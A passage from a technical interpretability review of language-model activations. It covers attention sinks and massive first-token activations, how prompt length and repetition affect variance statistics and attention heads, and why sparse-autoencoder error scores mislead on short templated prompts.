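The loss is the average surprise per token, so a rise from 2.69 to 7.56 means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 130. A model trained with BOS always at the start can fail almost completely without it, and a template study that omits the token would be examining a broken model. A model trained with BOS before each document performs almost as well without it, even though fewer of its heads have a sink. Gemma-2-2B, which loses its dominant direction, looks more like the first case, and Llama-3.1-8B, which keeps its dominant direction, looks more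 like the second. This is only suggestive, because Barbero and colleagues measured attention and loss rather than variance.

*Attention Needs to Focus* reports experiments that inserted a fixed mask token at a chosen position in every training sequence. The mask token drew attention away from the first token when placed second, but the first token became the attention sink again when the mask token was placed about sixteenth or later.

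With intra-document masking, the first token of every document attends only to itself, even when the document begins in the middle of a packed context. Such tokens occur once per document rather than once per context, so a 14-token prompt resembles the opening of any training document. Comparing a template with full packed contexts would overstate how unusual it is for a model trained this way.

### Prompt length

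For Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan also varied context length, using 100,000 activations from layer 6 at each length. The PC1 share was 87.6% for contexts of 128 tokens, 66.6% for 512 and 33.0% for 2,049. The longest contexts are packed, so they differ in more than length, but leaving out the separators lowered the share only to 31.6%. Their six-model experiment also has a version with a 512-token limit, but its passages averaged only about 100 tokens, so it is not a useful test of length.

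A simplified model with one outlier per context reproduces most of the fall. In the earlier formula for the PC1 share, p is then 1/n for contexts of n tokens. With r for the outlier's squared distance relative to the ordinary variance, D²/σ², the formula becomes

share = p(1 − p)r / (p(1 − p)r + 1).

The measured share at 128 tokens requires r ≈ 912. Keeping that value for other lengths gives the last column below.

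| Tokens per context | Measured share | Share from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | not measured | 98% |
| 77 | 92.4% | 92% |
| 128 | 87.6% | 87.6% (used for the fit) |
| 512 | 66.6% | 64% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 31% |

The 77-token row comes from the six-model experiment and was not used in the fit, so it is a fair check. The 15-token row, the length of the IOI sentence plus one special token, is an extrapolation.

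The assumption of one outlier per context is false for this model. At 128 tokens, 80.0% of the variance still lies along PC1 after the first position is removed, so there must be other outliers. At 512 tokens, the share is 55.0%. It would have stayed at 80% if the later outliers occurred at a steady rate, for example at every full stop, and fallen to 50% if each context had a fixed number of them. The measured share is much closer to 50%, so most of the later outliers seem to occur a fixed number of times per context. This explains why a formula with one outlier fits so well.

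Some outlier tokens may come too late to appear in a 15-token prompt. If the first token were the only outlier, its part of the fitted variance would still make up about 96% of the total. The true share for templates could be higher, because sentences from one pattern vary less than natural text, which lowers the total variance.

GPT-2 fits the one-outlier assumption better, because its PC1 share almost vanishes without the first token. Its measured share of 96.7% implies r ≈ 2,250. With that value, the formula gives shares of 99% for 14-token prompts and 69% for full 1,024-token contexts, though these are calculated rather than measured.

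These extrapolations assume that the outlier is equally extreme in short and long inputs and in different kinds of text. Owen and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They averaged the massive activations over 100 samples of RedPajama, a pretraining corpus, separately for starting tokens and all other tokens, then substituted these averages for the actual values on three other text collections. In LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on Wikipedia text was 5.13 both before and after the substitution. The values therefore hardly depend on the text, though none of the collections consisted of templates.

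Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a related result that does not require the other tokens to be alike. They work with activations before subtracting the mean. Let M be the squared length of the BOS vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the other vectors. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the other vectors align with BOS. The total squared projection onto the most dominant direction is then at least M + αR, because projecting every vector onto the direction of BOS already gives that amount. With c = M/R, the dominant direction has a share of the total squared length of at least

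(c + α) / (c + 1).

As a prompt gets longer, R grows and M does not. If the BOS vector's norm is 100 times that of each other vector and α is zero, the bound falls from 99.9% at 14 tokens to 91% at 1,024. This ratio of norms varies between models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes first-token activations hundreds or even thousands of times larger than those of other tokens, and at such ratios even a long context would have a dominant direction. On 100 RedPajama texts, the bound nearly matched the measured values in the middle layers of Pythia-410M.

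### Means, principal components, cosine similarity and probes

The fitted r of 912 for Pythia-160M shows how much a short prompt can distort common statistics. It puts the outlier about 30σ from the centre of the other tokens, where σ is the typical distance of those tokens from their centre. The following figures all come from the simplified model.

A single outlier token 30σ from the others shifts the mean over all n tokens by 30σ/n, which is 2σ for a 15-token prompt and 0.015σ for a 2,049-token context. A large difference between the average activations of templates and long documents may therefore be due to their lengths and not to the wording of the templates.

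The first principal component separates first tokens from all others, and a plot of the first two components shows the other tokens bunched together. Keeping only the leading components therefore favours this separation over differences in content. A direction's variance also doesn't reliably indicate its importance. When Owen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero where they first appeared, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.13 to almost 9,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 30.4 to 30.6 in GPT-2.

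Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, and researchers often subtract the dataset mean before computing it. If first tokens have pulled that mean away by a distance δ, the subtraction adds the same shift to every other vector. Two vectors whose deviations from their own centre are unrelated then have a similarity of about

δ² / (δ² + σ²).

With δ = 2σ, this similarity is 0.8, compared with 0.05 in contexts of 128 tokens, so unrelated words in a short template could appear to have very similar representations. First tokens resemble one another for a different reason. Peng and colleagues found that after two layers of Llama-3.1-8B, first-token activations had a cosine similarity close to 1 with their average, regardless of the text and even without a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token.

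A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as "this token is a name", from an activation. A probe trained on every token of a template can get one token in 14 right by detecting the first token's outlying activation, since the first word of "When Mary and John" is never a name. A second problem arises from scaling, because researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training. Suppose, for illustration, that in one coordinate the first token lies 1,000 standard deviations from the other tokens, using the standard deviation of those other tokens. Scaling then shrinks the variation among the other tokens by a factor of about 250 with 15-token prompts and about 31 with 1,024-token contexts. The same activation therefore has different scaled values in the two datasets unless both use the same scaling.

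### Leaving out the first token or keeping only the last

Based on Delisle and Tan's figures, excluding the first token before computing these statistics is a sufficient correction for GPT-2 and for Llama-3.1-8B with BOS. For Gemma-2-2B, researchers need to check that this step actually removes BOS. Excluding the first token is not enough for Qwen-2.5-7B, the Pythia models, or Llama without BOS.

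A cut-off on vector length is more general because it catches outliers wherever they occur. Delisle and Tan tried this on Qwen3-8B. At layer 7, excluding activations more than five times as long as the median removed 0.8% of them, or about one per 128-token context, and lowered the PC1 share from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cut-offs of 10 and 20 times the median gave identical results, so the outliers form a separate group at that layer. At layer 30, a cut-off of 20 times the median removed nothing and left the share at 75%. Anyone using this method should therefore check the distribution of lengths at each layer.

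Many template studies use only the activation at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. This almost entirely avoids the problem of mixing first-token activations with the rest. Each prompt contributes one activation, never from the first position, so the dataset mean and principal components describe a single kind of token. Prompt length also doesn't affect the proportion of first tokens in the data.

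Analyzing only the last position of a short prompt does not fully avoid early-position effects, because the last token is still an early token and its activation includes information that attention heads have copied from the first position. In the IOI sentence, the last token is always "to", so its activation should vary much less than the activation at a random position in natural text. Some models also have massive activations at words like "to". Measuring the activation vector's norm would show whether this happens. This restriction also doesn't help methods that use earlier positions, such as patching the activation of a repeated name or averaging a head's output over the whole prompt.

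### Templates and natural text compared by position

No published study appears to have measured activation variance at each position on both a standard templated dataset and natural text. The nearest evidence comes from *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026), a study of how LLaMA-3-8B represents nouns, verbs and other word classes. It used a corpus of natural sentences to find sparse-autoencoder features that indicate each class, then tested those features on short templates such as "I see the dog" and "There is a dog".

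In the templates, a group of features that appeared to respond to pronouns were responding to the first word, whatever its class. When Bondielli and colleagues added a prefix of a different word class, all of these features activated on the new first word instead. This is direct evidence that position can confound results from templates.

It does not show that templates differ from natural text in this respect. The natural sentences averaged about 18 words, and the researchers seem to have run them through the model one at a time, so the natural set also had many early positions. They worked at layer 30, close to the output, and did not report variance for either set.

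The missing experiment would cut natural documents to their first 14 tokens and compare their activations with those of 14-token templates at each position. Because length and position would match, any difference would come from the words.

The causal mask guarantees that prompts with the same opening have identical activations throughout that opening. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes this for chat-formatted inputs, where all activations before the user's text are identical across prompts. If 160 different nouns fill the last slot of the template "I see the dog", the activations at the first three words are identical in all 160 prompts and only the activation at the fourth varies, whereas natural openings vary from the first word. A templated dataset can therefore contain far fewer distinct activations than tokens, and variance pooled across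 its positions mostly reflects differences between positions.

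## Experiments that repeat tokens or passages

The attention formula implies that repeating a name once should change its activation much less than placing it near the start of a text. Most experiments on repetition use stronger repetition than a template does, from one word repeated thousands of times to a whole sentence stated twice. They therefore put limits on the effect of repeating a name once, but rarely measure it.

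### One token repeated many times

Yona and colleagues fed four models long runs of a single word and measured the length of each token's activation after the early layer that makes the first token's activation massive. In Llama-2-7B, the repeated word's activations grew as the run went on, until they were about as long as the BOS token's. Tokens from ordinary text (Shakespeare's writing) had far shorter activations. In middle layers, the repeated word also received about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence.

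To find the cause, the researchers ranked individual neurons, the units inside a feed-forward network, by how much each one added to the BOS token's activation. They then set the top-ranked neurons to zero. Zeroing one or two was enough to shorten the activation vectors of both the BOS token and the repeated words.

| Model | Copies needed | Neurons involved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | 450 | 1 |
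| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |

The candidate neurons were chosen using the BOS token alone, so their effect on the repeats is good evidence that the same neurons produce the sinks on both. Long runs of a repeated token don't always produce a sink, however. In Llama-2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" produced none, and Yona and colleagues do not establish why.

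In Llama-2, heads in the first attention layer tend to give little weight to tokens identical to the current one and attend mostly to other words. The first token has no other words to attend to, and a token late in a long run of repeats has hardly any. The second "John" in the IOI sentence has eight different words before it, so this account predicts no massive activation there. Yona and colleagues found this mechanism only in Llama-2.

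The repeat counts are probably so high because a BOS token came before the run. Without that prefix, short runs are enough in models with rotary position embeddings. For this case, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports the share of heads with a first-token sink, again with a threshold of 0.3, for natural text, random tokens and one repeated token.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
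|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |

A head that spreads its attention equally over 64 tokens, the paper's usual sequence length, gives the first token an average weight of only 0.07, so equal attention would produce the zeros. Random tokens lower the share much less, although they are about as improbable as text can be, so improbable wording and repetition affect the sink differently. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, even filling the whole sequence with one token removes only about a fifth of the sinks. One repeated name should barely affect them, though nobody seems to have checked this in GPT-2 small.

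Example attention maps in *Attention Needs to Focus* show the same contrast between GPT-2 and Llama 2 when the input is the word "the" repeated. Bloom, a multilingual model that lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens, also loses its attention sink.

The same comparison includes GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model that keeps its sink even though it uses rotary embeddings. Its heads add a learned constant c to the denominator of the softmax. If all tokens have the same score s, then t copies of a word together receive a weight of

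t · exp(s) / (t · exp(s) + c),

which rises with t instead of always being one. The first copy's output is therefore shorter than that of later copies, and identical tokens no longer have identical activations. The equality of repeated tokens is thus a property of standard softmax attention, and newer designs can break it.

### A few copies instead of hundreds

A template usually repeats a name once, so small repeat counts matter more than large ones. Peng and colleagues repeated the first token of a text between one and eight times and measured the loss on the tokens after the repeats. They used 1,024 samples of educational web text, each with at most 64 tokens.

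Without BOS, one extra copy of the first word raised the loss from 2.79 to 2.81 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.32 to 3.36 in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore fell by about 2% and 4%, respectively. With eight copies in total, the losses were 2.90 and 3.66. Repeating the BOS token raised the loss more, from 2.66 to 2.93 in the larger model and from 3.22 to 3.92 in the smaller one.

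These copies are at the start of the text, so each has the same activation as a lone first token. Llama predicts text nearly as well as usual when two tokens are in this first-token state, and somewhat worse when eight are. Part of the increase in loss may reflect how odd a doubled opening word is. A template is a milder case, because its repeated name comes after other words, with different words in between. But loss is a coarse measure, and it can change only a little even when the activations change more.

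### Repeated passages and the text around them

With longer repeated passages, the preceding text affects which heads take part. Mahaut and Franzon (2025) studied this in Pythia-1.4B in *Repetitions are not all alike*. They gave the model the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences from the Pile, a large pretraining corpus. The model always chose the most likely next token, and in 82% of cases it eventually repeated a passage in a loop. They then made a second prompt from each loop, containing only the passage, written twice. The model continued both prompts with exactly the same tokens, so any internal difference had to come from the context.

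The model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the first cycle when they followed natural text. After the bare copies, the probability started much lower and rose sharply around the second cycle. To compare attention heads, Mahaut and Franzon trained a linear map from each head's output to the vocabulary and used it to estimate how strongly the head favoured the next token of the loop over the most likely alternative.

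One head in layer 4 and one in layer 9 favoured the loop in both conditions. They peaked later after natural text, once the context contained two copies of the passage. A head in layer 8 favoured the loop after natural text but opposed it after bare copies, and a head in layer 10 was active only after bare copies. Short templated prompts, like the bare copies, have no earlier text, so a researcher who used only such prompts could miss the head in layer 8.

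The evidence for separate mechanisms is suggestive. Mahaut and Franzon estimated the heads' contributions from their outputs, without ablating the heads. They also kept only natural prompts that led to loops, which may account for some of the early confidence. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the same two heads dominated in both conditions.

The study's only intervention was to have the model sample at random from the most likely tokens, which left the activations unchanged. When the prompt already contained several copies, the bare-copy condition still produced nearly the same loop, while the natural condition often switched to a different one. This confirms that the two contexts lead to different output probabilities, but it doesn't show which heads are responsible.

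The effect of repetition also depends on where researchers measure the model's prediction. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, began each prompt with up to 30 copies of a noun. Wang then measured the probability the model gave that noun as the next word, either directly after the copies or after a full stop and an unfinished sentence such as "The topic was".

Directly after the copies, the noun's probability rose with repetition and levelled off at about 20 copies in the three models tested. After the unfinished sentence, it rose and then fell. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the average probability reached 0.125 at five copies but fell to 0.062 at 30. Both prompts begin with the same copies, so in Qwen2.5 the repeated words have identical activations in both. A researcher who examined only those activations could not tell whether repetition would raise or lower the noun's probability.

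Wang reports that the probability falls after the unfinished sentence in all 13 models, but the statistic behind this count is weak. For each noun, it is the difference between the highest probability and the probability at 30 copies, divided by the highest. The highest probability can be the one at 30 copies, so the statistic is never negative, and random variation alone would make its average positive. The average curves are better evidence, and they peak before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models. Cutting the prompt from 30 copies to three clearly raised the probability in two of four models, had an uncertain effect in a third, and lowered it in the fourth.

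It is also unclear whether exact repetition causes the fall. When Wang replaced the 30 copies with random words, or with 30 copies of "table", the noun's probability dropped below 0.001, but these prompts no longer contained the noun. None of the six conditions includes a prompt with three copies of the noun and 27 other words, which would separate repetition from length.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the total attention from the answer position to the repeated words grew from 0.11 at three copies to 0.47 at 30, even though the noun's probability fell. Wang measured this for only ten nouns and did not intervene on attention, so the result shows only a correlation between attention and the prediction. The fall in probability is likely irrelevant to a template with two copies of a name, since the average curve peaks at three or more copies in 11 of the 13 models.

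### Random sequences as a test for induction heads

One standard experiment uses repetition deliberately, to find heads that copy. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give a model a random sequence of tokens and then the same sequence again. A head counts as an induction head if it meets two conditions in the second copy:

- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that followed the current token the first time.
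- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

If the sequence is A B C D A, an induction head at the second A attends to B and makes B a more likely next token. In small models, Olsson and colleagues traced this to two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of B records that A came before it. The later head uses this record to find B when the current token is A.

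The tokens have to be random so that only copying can explain a correct prediction. In ordinary text, a model might predict "store" after "went to the" because the phrase is common. If researchers draw tokens uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, no predictor can have an expected loss below ln 50,257, or about 10.8, on the first copy. A model that copies perfectly could bring the loss close to zero on the second copy, so the drop measures only copying.

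A high score on a repeated-token test means that a head can copy from an earlier occurrence, but measuring how often it does so in normal use requires tests on web text. Olsson and colleagues argue that these heads account for much of a model's ability to use its context. They ran more than 50,000 head ablations across 34 models. Their causal evidence is strongest for small models without feed-forward networks, while their evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

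An induction head needs only one earlier copy to work, so this result is more relevant to templates than the results on long runs. At the second "John" in the sentence about Mary and John, an induction head would attend to "went", the word after the first "John". It would then raise the probability of "went", although the sentence continues with "gave".

### Templates that state a sentence twice

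Some templates repeat most of a sentence, not just a name. In 2024, Ortu and colleagues built prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" to study how a model resolves a conflict between a fact it has learned and a false statement in the prompt. The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". The two sentences are identical up to the missing word, so the model can also produce "Google" by completing the repetition.

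In their replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) replaced the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 small gave the true answer for 5% of prompts with the verbatim repeat (304 of 6,098) and 50% with the question (2,158 of 4,329). Replacing "Redefine" with other opening words, such as "Review" or "Assess", changed the share much less, to between 1.9% and 6.4%.

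Besides being worded differently, the question set may contain better-known facts, because Dotsinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement, and they added new prompts. The question format lowered the false answer's logit by about 20% in GPT-2 small, but by less than 10% in the larger models Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

A second replication, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), gives a cleaner comparison. It writes each sentence in three patterns. The plain pattern is "iPhone was developed by Google". The other two introduce the subject first, with "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google" or "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by Google". Each prompt contains a false statement and a sentence to complete, and the experiment covers every combination of patterns for the two. The table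 gives the number of true answers from GPT-2 in 10,000 prompts.

| Pattern of the false statement | Completing the plain pattern | Completing "Consider" | Completing "Many people know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 412 | 603 | 749 |
| "Consider" | 2,186 | 45 | 259 |
| "Many people know" | 1,928 | 761 | 10 |

In every column, true answers are rarest when the two patterns match. For the plain pattern, a different first sentence raised the share of true answers from 4% to about 20%. The facts and the sentence to complete are the same within a column, so they can't explain the difference. In all nine combinations, the same words, such as "was developed by", come directly before both the false answer and the blank. An induction head could use that match in every combination, so the extra copying must depend on similarity over a longer stretch of text.

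The repeated pattern also affected how researchers described individual attention heads. Ortu and colleagues identified two late heads in GPT-2 that favour the true answer. Dotsinski and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by five, which raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46% on the verbatim prompts. With the question format, the share was about the same without any intervention.

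Campregher and colleagues then put the true answer in the first sentence, so that copying gave the right result. Strengthening the same heads now made GPT-2 less accurate. It gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when the heads were strengthened by a factor of five, and less than 70% with a factor of ten. The heads therefore seem to suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true. In the original prompts the copied answer was always false, so suppressing copying looked the same as supporting facts.

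### One repeated name

The IOI template repeats a name but not the words around it. "John" follows "and" the first time and a comma the second time, and different words come after it. There is therefore little reason to expect an ordinary 15-token prompt with one repeated name to produce the strong copying seen with verbatim sentences or the massive activations seen in long runs of repeated tokens. The copying result does apply to templates like the "Redefine" prompts.

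Attention heads that detect an earlier copy of a token can still respond to the second "John" and change its activation, but they can do the same when a name recurs in a news article. To learn whether the template produces anything unusual, researchers would have to compare the second "John" with names that recur at the same position and after the same gap in natural text, which none of these experiments does.

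### Repetition within a prompt and across a dataset

Templated datasets also repeat the same sentence pattern from one prompt to the next. The model processes each prompt separately, so the activation at the second "John" in an IOI sentence is the same whether the dataset contains one such sentence or 100,000. Copying heads can use the repeated pattern only if researchers join several prompts into one context, for example as worked examples before a question.

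Repetition across a dataset narrows the sample instead. Suppose a head's average effect varies between sentence patterns with standard deviation τ, and between different names and objects within a pattern with standard deviation σ. With k patterns and m sentences from each, the variance of the overall average is

τ²/k + σ²/(km).

Adding names and objects reduces only the second term. With the 15 IOI patterns, the standard error cannot fall below τ/√15, or about a quarter of τ, however many sentences researchers generate. Even this limit assumes that the patterns are a random sample of the sentences of interest, which hand-written patterns are not.

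The "Redefine" dataset is large but narrow. GPT-2's version has 10,000 prompts, and Dotsinski and colleagues found that more than half concern vehicles or computers. Many of these name a product that includes its maker, such as "Honda Aviator", so the prompt contains the true answer. Campregher and colleagues found the true answer inside the subject in 62% of the prompts. When they strengthened the two late heads by a factor of ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71% of those prompts but only 23% of the others. The overall average therefore depends heavily on the proportion of prompts that contain the answer, which would differ in another dataset.

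## Sparse-autoencoder error and feature counts on short and unfamiliar inputs

If SAEs reconstruct unfamiliar activations badly, as one might expect, researchers could run an SAE on a templated dataset and treat a large error as a warning that the activations are unfamiliar. However, the usual error score also depends on input length and on a few extreme tokens. On ordinary text, both can make short inputs look easier to reconstruct than they are.

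### Splitting the error along the first principal component

Let x be an activation, x̂ the SAE's reconstruction of it and μ the mean activation. The fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²,

where both sums run over all tokens. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always outputs the mean scores 1.

Every error vector has a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The same holds for x − μ. Write E₁ and V₁ for the total squared error and total variation along PC1, and E₂ and V₂ for those in all other directions. With w = V₁/(V₁ + V₂), which is the PC1 share,

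FVU = (E₁ + E₂)/(V₁ + V₂) = w · (E₁/V₁) + (1 − w) · (E₂/V₂).

The ratio E₂/V₂ is the content FVU. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, the error along PC1 was less than 0.3% of the total error. For these SAEs, the first term is negligible and

FVU ≈ (1 − w) × content FVU.

If the PC1 share is close to 1, the total FVU is therefore tiny even when the SAE reconstructs everything else badly. The next table gives their results on 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

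| Model | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 |

Of the four SAEs, the Qwen SAE has the best total score but the worst content score. It leaves a third of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

### The same SAE on longer and shorter contexts

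The first principal component (PC1) accounts for a smaller share of the variance as contexts get longer, so the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) should rise with length even if the sparse autoencoder (SAE) works equally well at every length. Delisle and Tan tested a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on 100,000 activations at each of three context lengths. The SAE has 32,768 features and uses 32 of them per token.

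| Tokens per context | Total FVU | Content FVU | Total FVU, first token left out | Content FVU, first token left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.024 | 0.194 | 0.040 | 0.203 |
| 512 | 0.063 | 0.189 | 0.086 | 0.191 |
| 2,049 | 0.119 | 0.178 | not measured | not measured |

The SAE's total FVU is a fifth as high at 128 tokens as at 2,049, but its content FVU is 9% higher. The formula accounts for this difference: from the longest context to the shortest, 1 − w shrinks by a factor of 5.4, and the slightly higher content FVU offsets a little of that. First tokens and other outliers add much variance to the denominator but little error to the numerator, because the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost exactly. Leaving out the first token corrects only part of this effect in Pythia, which has other outliers later in the text.

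For a 15-token prompt, the one-outlier formula fitted earlier to this model gives a PC1 share of about 98%. If the content FVU stayed at 0.2, the total FVU would be about 0.0035, so the SAE would seem to explain 99.7% of the variance. Nobody seems to have measured this figure on templates, but the calculation shows that a low total FVU on short prompts is not evidence that their activations are familiar.

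The opposite error can occur when researchers keep only the last token of each prompt, such as the "to" that ends every IOI prompt, because its activations should vary little. Suppose, hypothetically, that the average squared error is 0.2, as it might be for ordinary tokens with a variance of 1, but the variance among the "to" activations is only 0.1. The FVU is then 2, although the SAE's errors are of normal size. This problem arises whenever the denominator is the variance of the templated dataset itself.

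Studies also differ in their choice of denominator. Delisle and Tan measure variation around the mean of the SAE's training data. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) compares the error with that of always predicting the dataset's mean. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) divides by the squared length of the activation without subtracting a mean. A comparison between templates and natural text should use one fixed denominator for both, or report the squared error per token.

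### Errors near the start of a text and beyond the training length

Squared error per token has no denominator to distort it, but it depends on the token's position. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues released *Gemma Scope*, a large set of SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They plotted the error of several middle-layer SAEs for the 9-billion-parameter model against token position in natural text, excluding BOS and other special tokens. The error was close to zero at the start and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. For the residual stream, it kept rising and gradually levelled off. For attention outputs, it was almost flat after about 100 tokens, and for feed-forward outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. Other models, layers and SAE sizes gave similar curves.

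They suggest that attention does more when the context is long, while feed-forward networks mostly process local patterns that need little context. A related explanation fits the residual stream, where an activation at position 3 can depend on only three tokens, so the SAE has less information to reconstruct than at position 300.

Most tokens in a 14-token prompt are at positions where the error is still rising, so the prompt's average error would be lower than a long document's unless the template were strange enough to outweigh the effect of position. A threshold set on whole documents could therefore miss an unusual short prompt.

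The low errors at early positions in Gemma are compatible with the slightly higher content FVU of short contexts in Pythia. Content FVU divides by the variance outside PC1, which may be smaller at early positions. The first ten positions also make up only 8% of the data in contexts of 128 tokens, so we can't infer the error at the very start of a text from the Pythia figures.

SAEs do worse on positions later than any they were trained on. He and colleagues trained 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B on documents cut to 1,024 tokens, then tested SAEs from the set on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the average error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active features per token rose from 50 to 55. The increase is mild, and it levelled off towards the end. Some of it may be because the long documents came from a different collection.

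The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reveal that an input has an unfamiliar length only when the input is longer than the contexts the SAE was trained on. A short prompt stays within the trained positions. Early positions are a small share of the data in a set of full-length contexts, but they are also where the SAE has the least to reconstruct.

### SAEs that never saw the extreme tokens

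Results differ when the SAE's training data left out tokens with massive activations. Many developers exclude these tokens. Lieberum et al. and He et al. both discarded activations of BOS and end-of-sequence tokens. For SAEs trained on a chat version of Gemma, Lieberum et al. also discarded the fixed tokens that open the user's message, because they have much larger norms and are identical in every document.

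Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations with a norm of at most ten times the median, after subtracting the mean, to see what such SAEs do with an extreme token. They then tested the SAEs on all tokens, and separately on the ordinary tokens below the cut-off.

| Model | Total FVU, all tokens: standard SAE | Total FVU, all tokens: filtered SAE | Content FVU, ordinary tokens: standard SAE | Content FVU, ordinary tokens: filtered SAE |
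|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0043 | 3.53 | 0.136 | 0.134 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0091 | 0.080 | 0.229 | 0.228 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0004 | 0.315 | 0.278 | 0.343 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0440 | 6.44 | 0.198 | 0.195 |

On ordinary tokens, filtering made almost no difference except in Qwen. With the extreme tokens included, the filtered GPT-2 SAE's error was 3.5 times that of always predicting the mean. By the decomposition above, about 70% of this error lay outside PC1, so the SAE was adding content absent from the activations as well as misjudging their size. Replacing GPT-2's activations with these reconstructions gave a loss of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE, so the typical probability of the correct next token was about 3.3 times lower.

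The original expectation predicts this large error, since these activations are unfamiliar to the SAE. But they are normal for the model, which has massive activations on all sorts of text. The error reflects only the SAE's training data, which differs here from the model's.

The resulting scores can be confusing, as they are for *Qwen Scope*, a set of SAEs released for Qwen3-8B in 2026. Its developers removed extreme activations from the training data but did not state a cut-off, so Delisle and Tan tried several. The table shows scores for the SAEs that use 50 features per token, with and without the 0.8% of tokens whose norm exceeded ten times the median.

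| Layer | Total FVU, all tokens | Total FVU, outliers left out | Content FVU, all tokens | Content FVU, outliers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 | 0.24 | 178 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Including the outliers quadruples the total FVU at layer 7 but reduces it to just over a quarter of its value at layer 30. At layer 18, the outliers add a lot of error but proportionally even more variance, so the total FVU falls by about a third, while the content FVU becomes about 60 times higher. The approximation that ignores error along PC1 is also inaccurate at layer 7, where PC1 accounts for about half of the total error.

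In a 15-token prompt, a single outlier makes up 6.7% of the tokens, about eight times the share in this test, so any failure on outliers would have about eight times the weight in the average error per token. A researcher who applied such an SAE to a template and averaged over all positions could get a large error unrelated to the template's wording.

Leaving BOS out of the average should prevent this in models where BOS is the only outlier, if the prompt includes BOS. That condition matters for the *Llama Scope* SAEs, because He and colleagues put BOS at the start of every training document. If a researcher runs a template through Llama-3.1-8B without BOS, the first word gets a massive activation instead. The SAE would have had little or no training on such activations, and a rule that skips special tokens would not exclude that word. Results from the filtered SAEs suggest that the error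 on it would be very large, though none of these studies measured this case.

Another remedy is to rescale each token's activation to the same length before it enters the SAE. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs do this after subtracting the mean of each vector's coordinates. Delisle and Tan found that for the same SAE, content FVU was 10.9 times total FVU in the original units but only 1.03 times in the normalised ones. When all activations have the same length, no token can dominate the variance through its length. The normalised score is therefore better for comparing short prompts with long ones, although position still affects the error.

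### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan propose a correction called PC1 bypass. They compute PC1 from the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what is left. When they use the SAE, they add the exact PC1 component back to its output. The model still receives the large values that its attention sinks depend on, but the SAE no longer has to represent them.

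Without this step, the standard SAEs, which can use 64 features per token, have almost none left for anything but PC1 on high-norm tokens. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the active features on these tokens pointed at least partly along PC1, compared with about 3 on ordinary tokens in GPT-2 and 27 in Qwen.

With bypass, content FVU fell in all nine models, by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the others. The extra loss from replacing the model's activations with reconstructions fell by 44% in Qwen, 8% in GPT-2 and 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. Bypass stores one extra number per token, the PC1 component. When the researchers removed one feature to compensate, Qwen kept 99% of its reduction in content FVU, and GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B kept 68% to 80% of theirs.

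Both the gains and the errors differ greatly between extreme and ordinary tokens. The next table gives the mean squared error outside PC1, which can be compared within a row but not between models.

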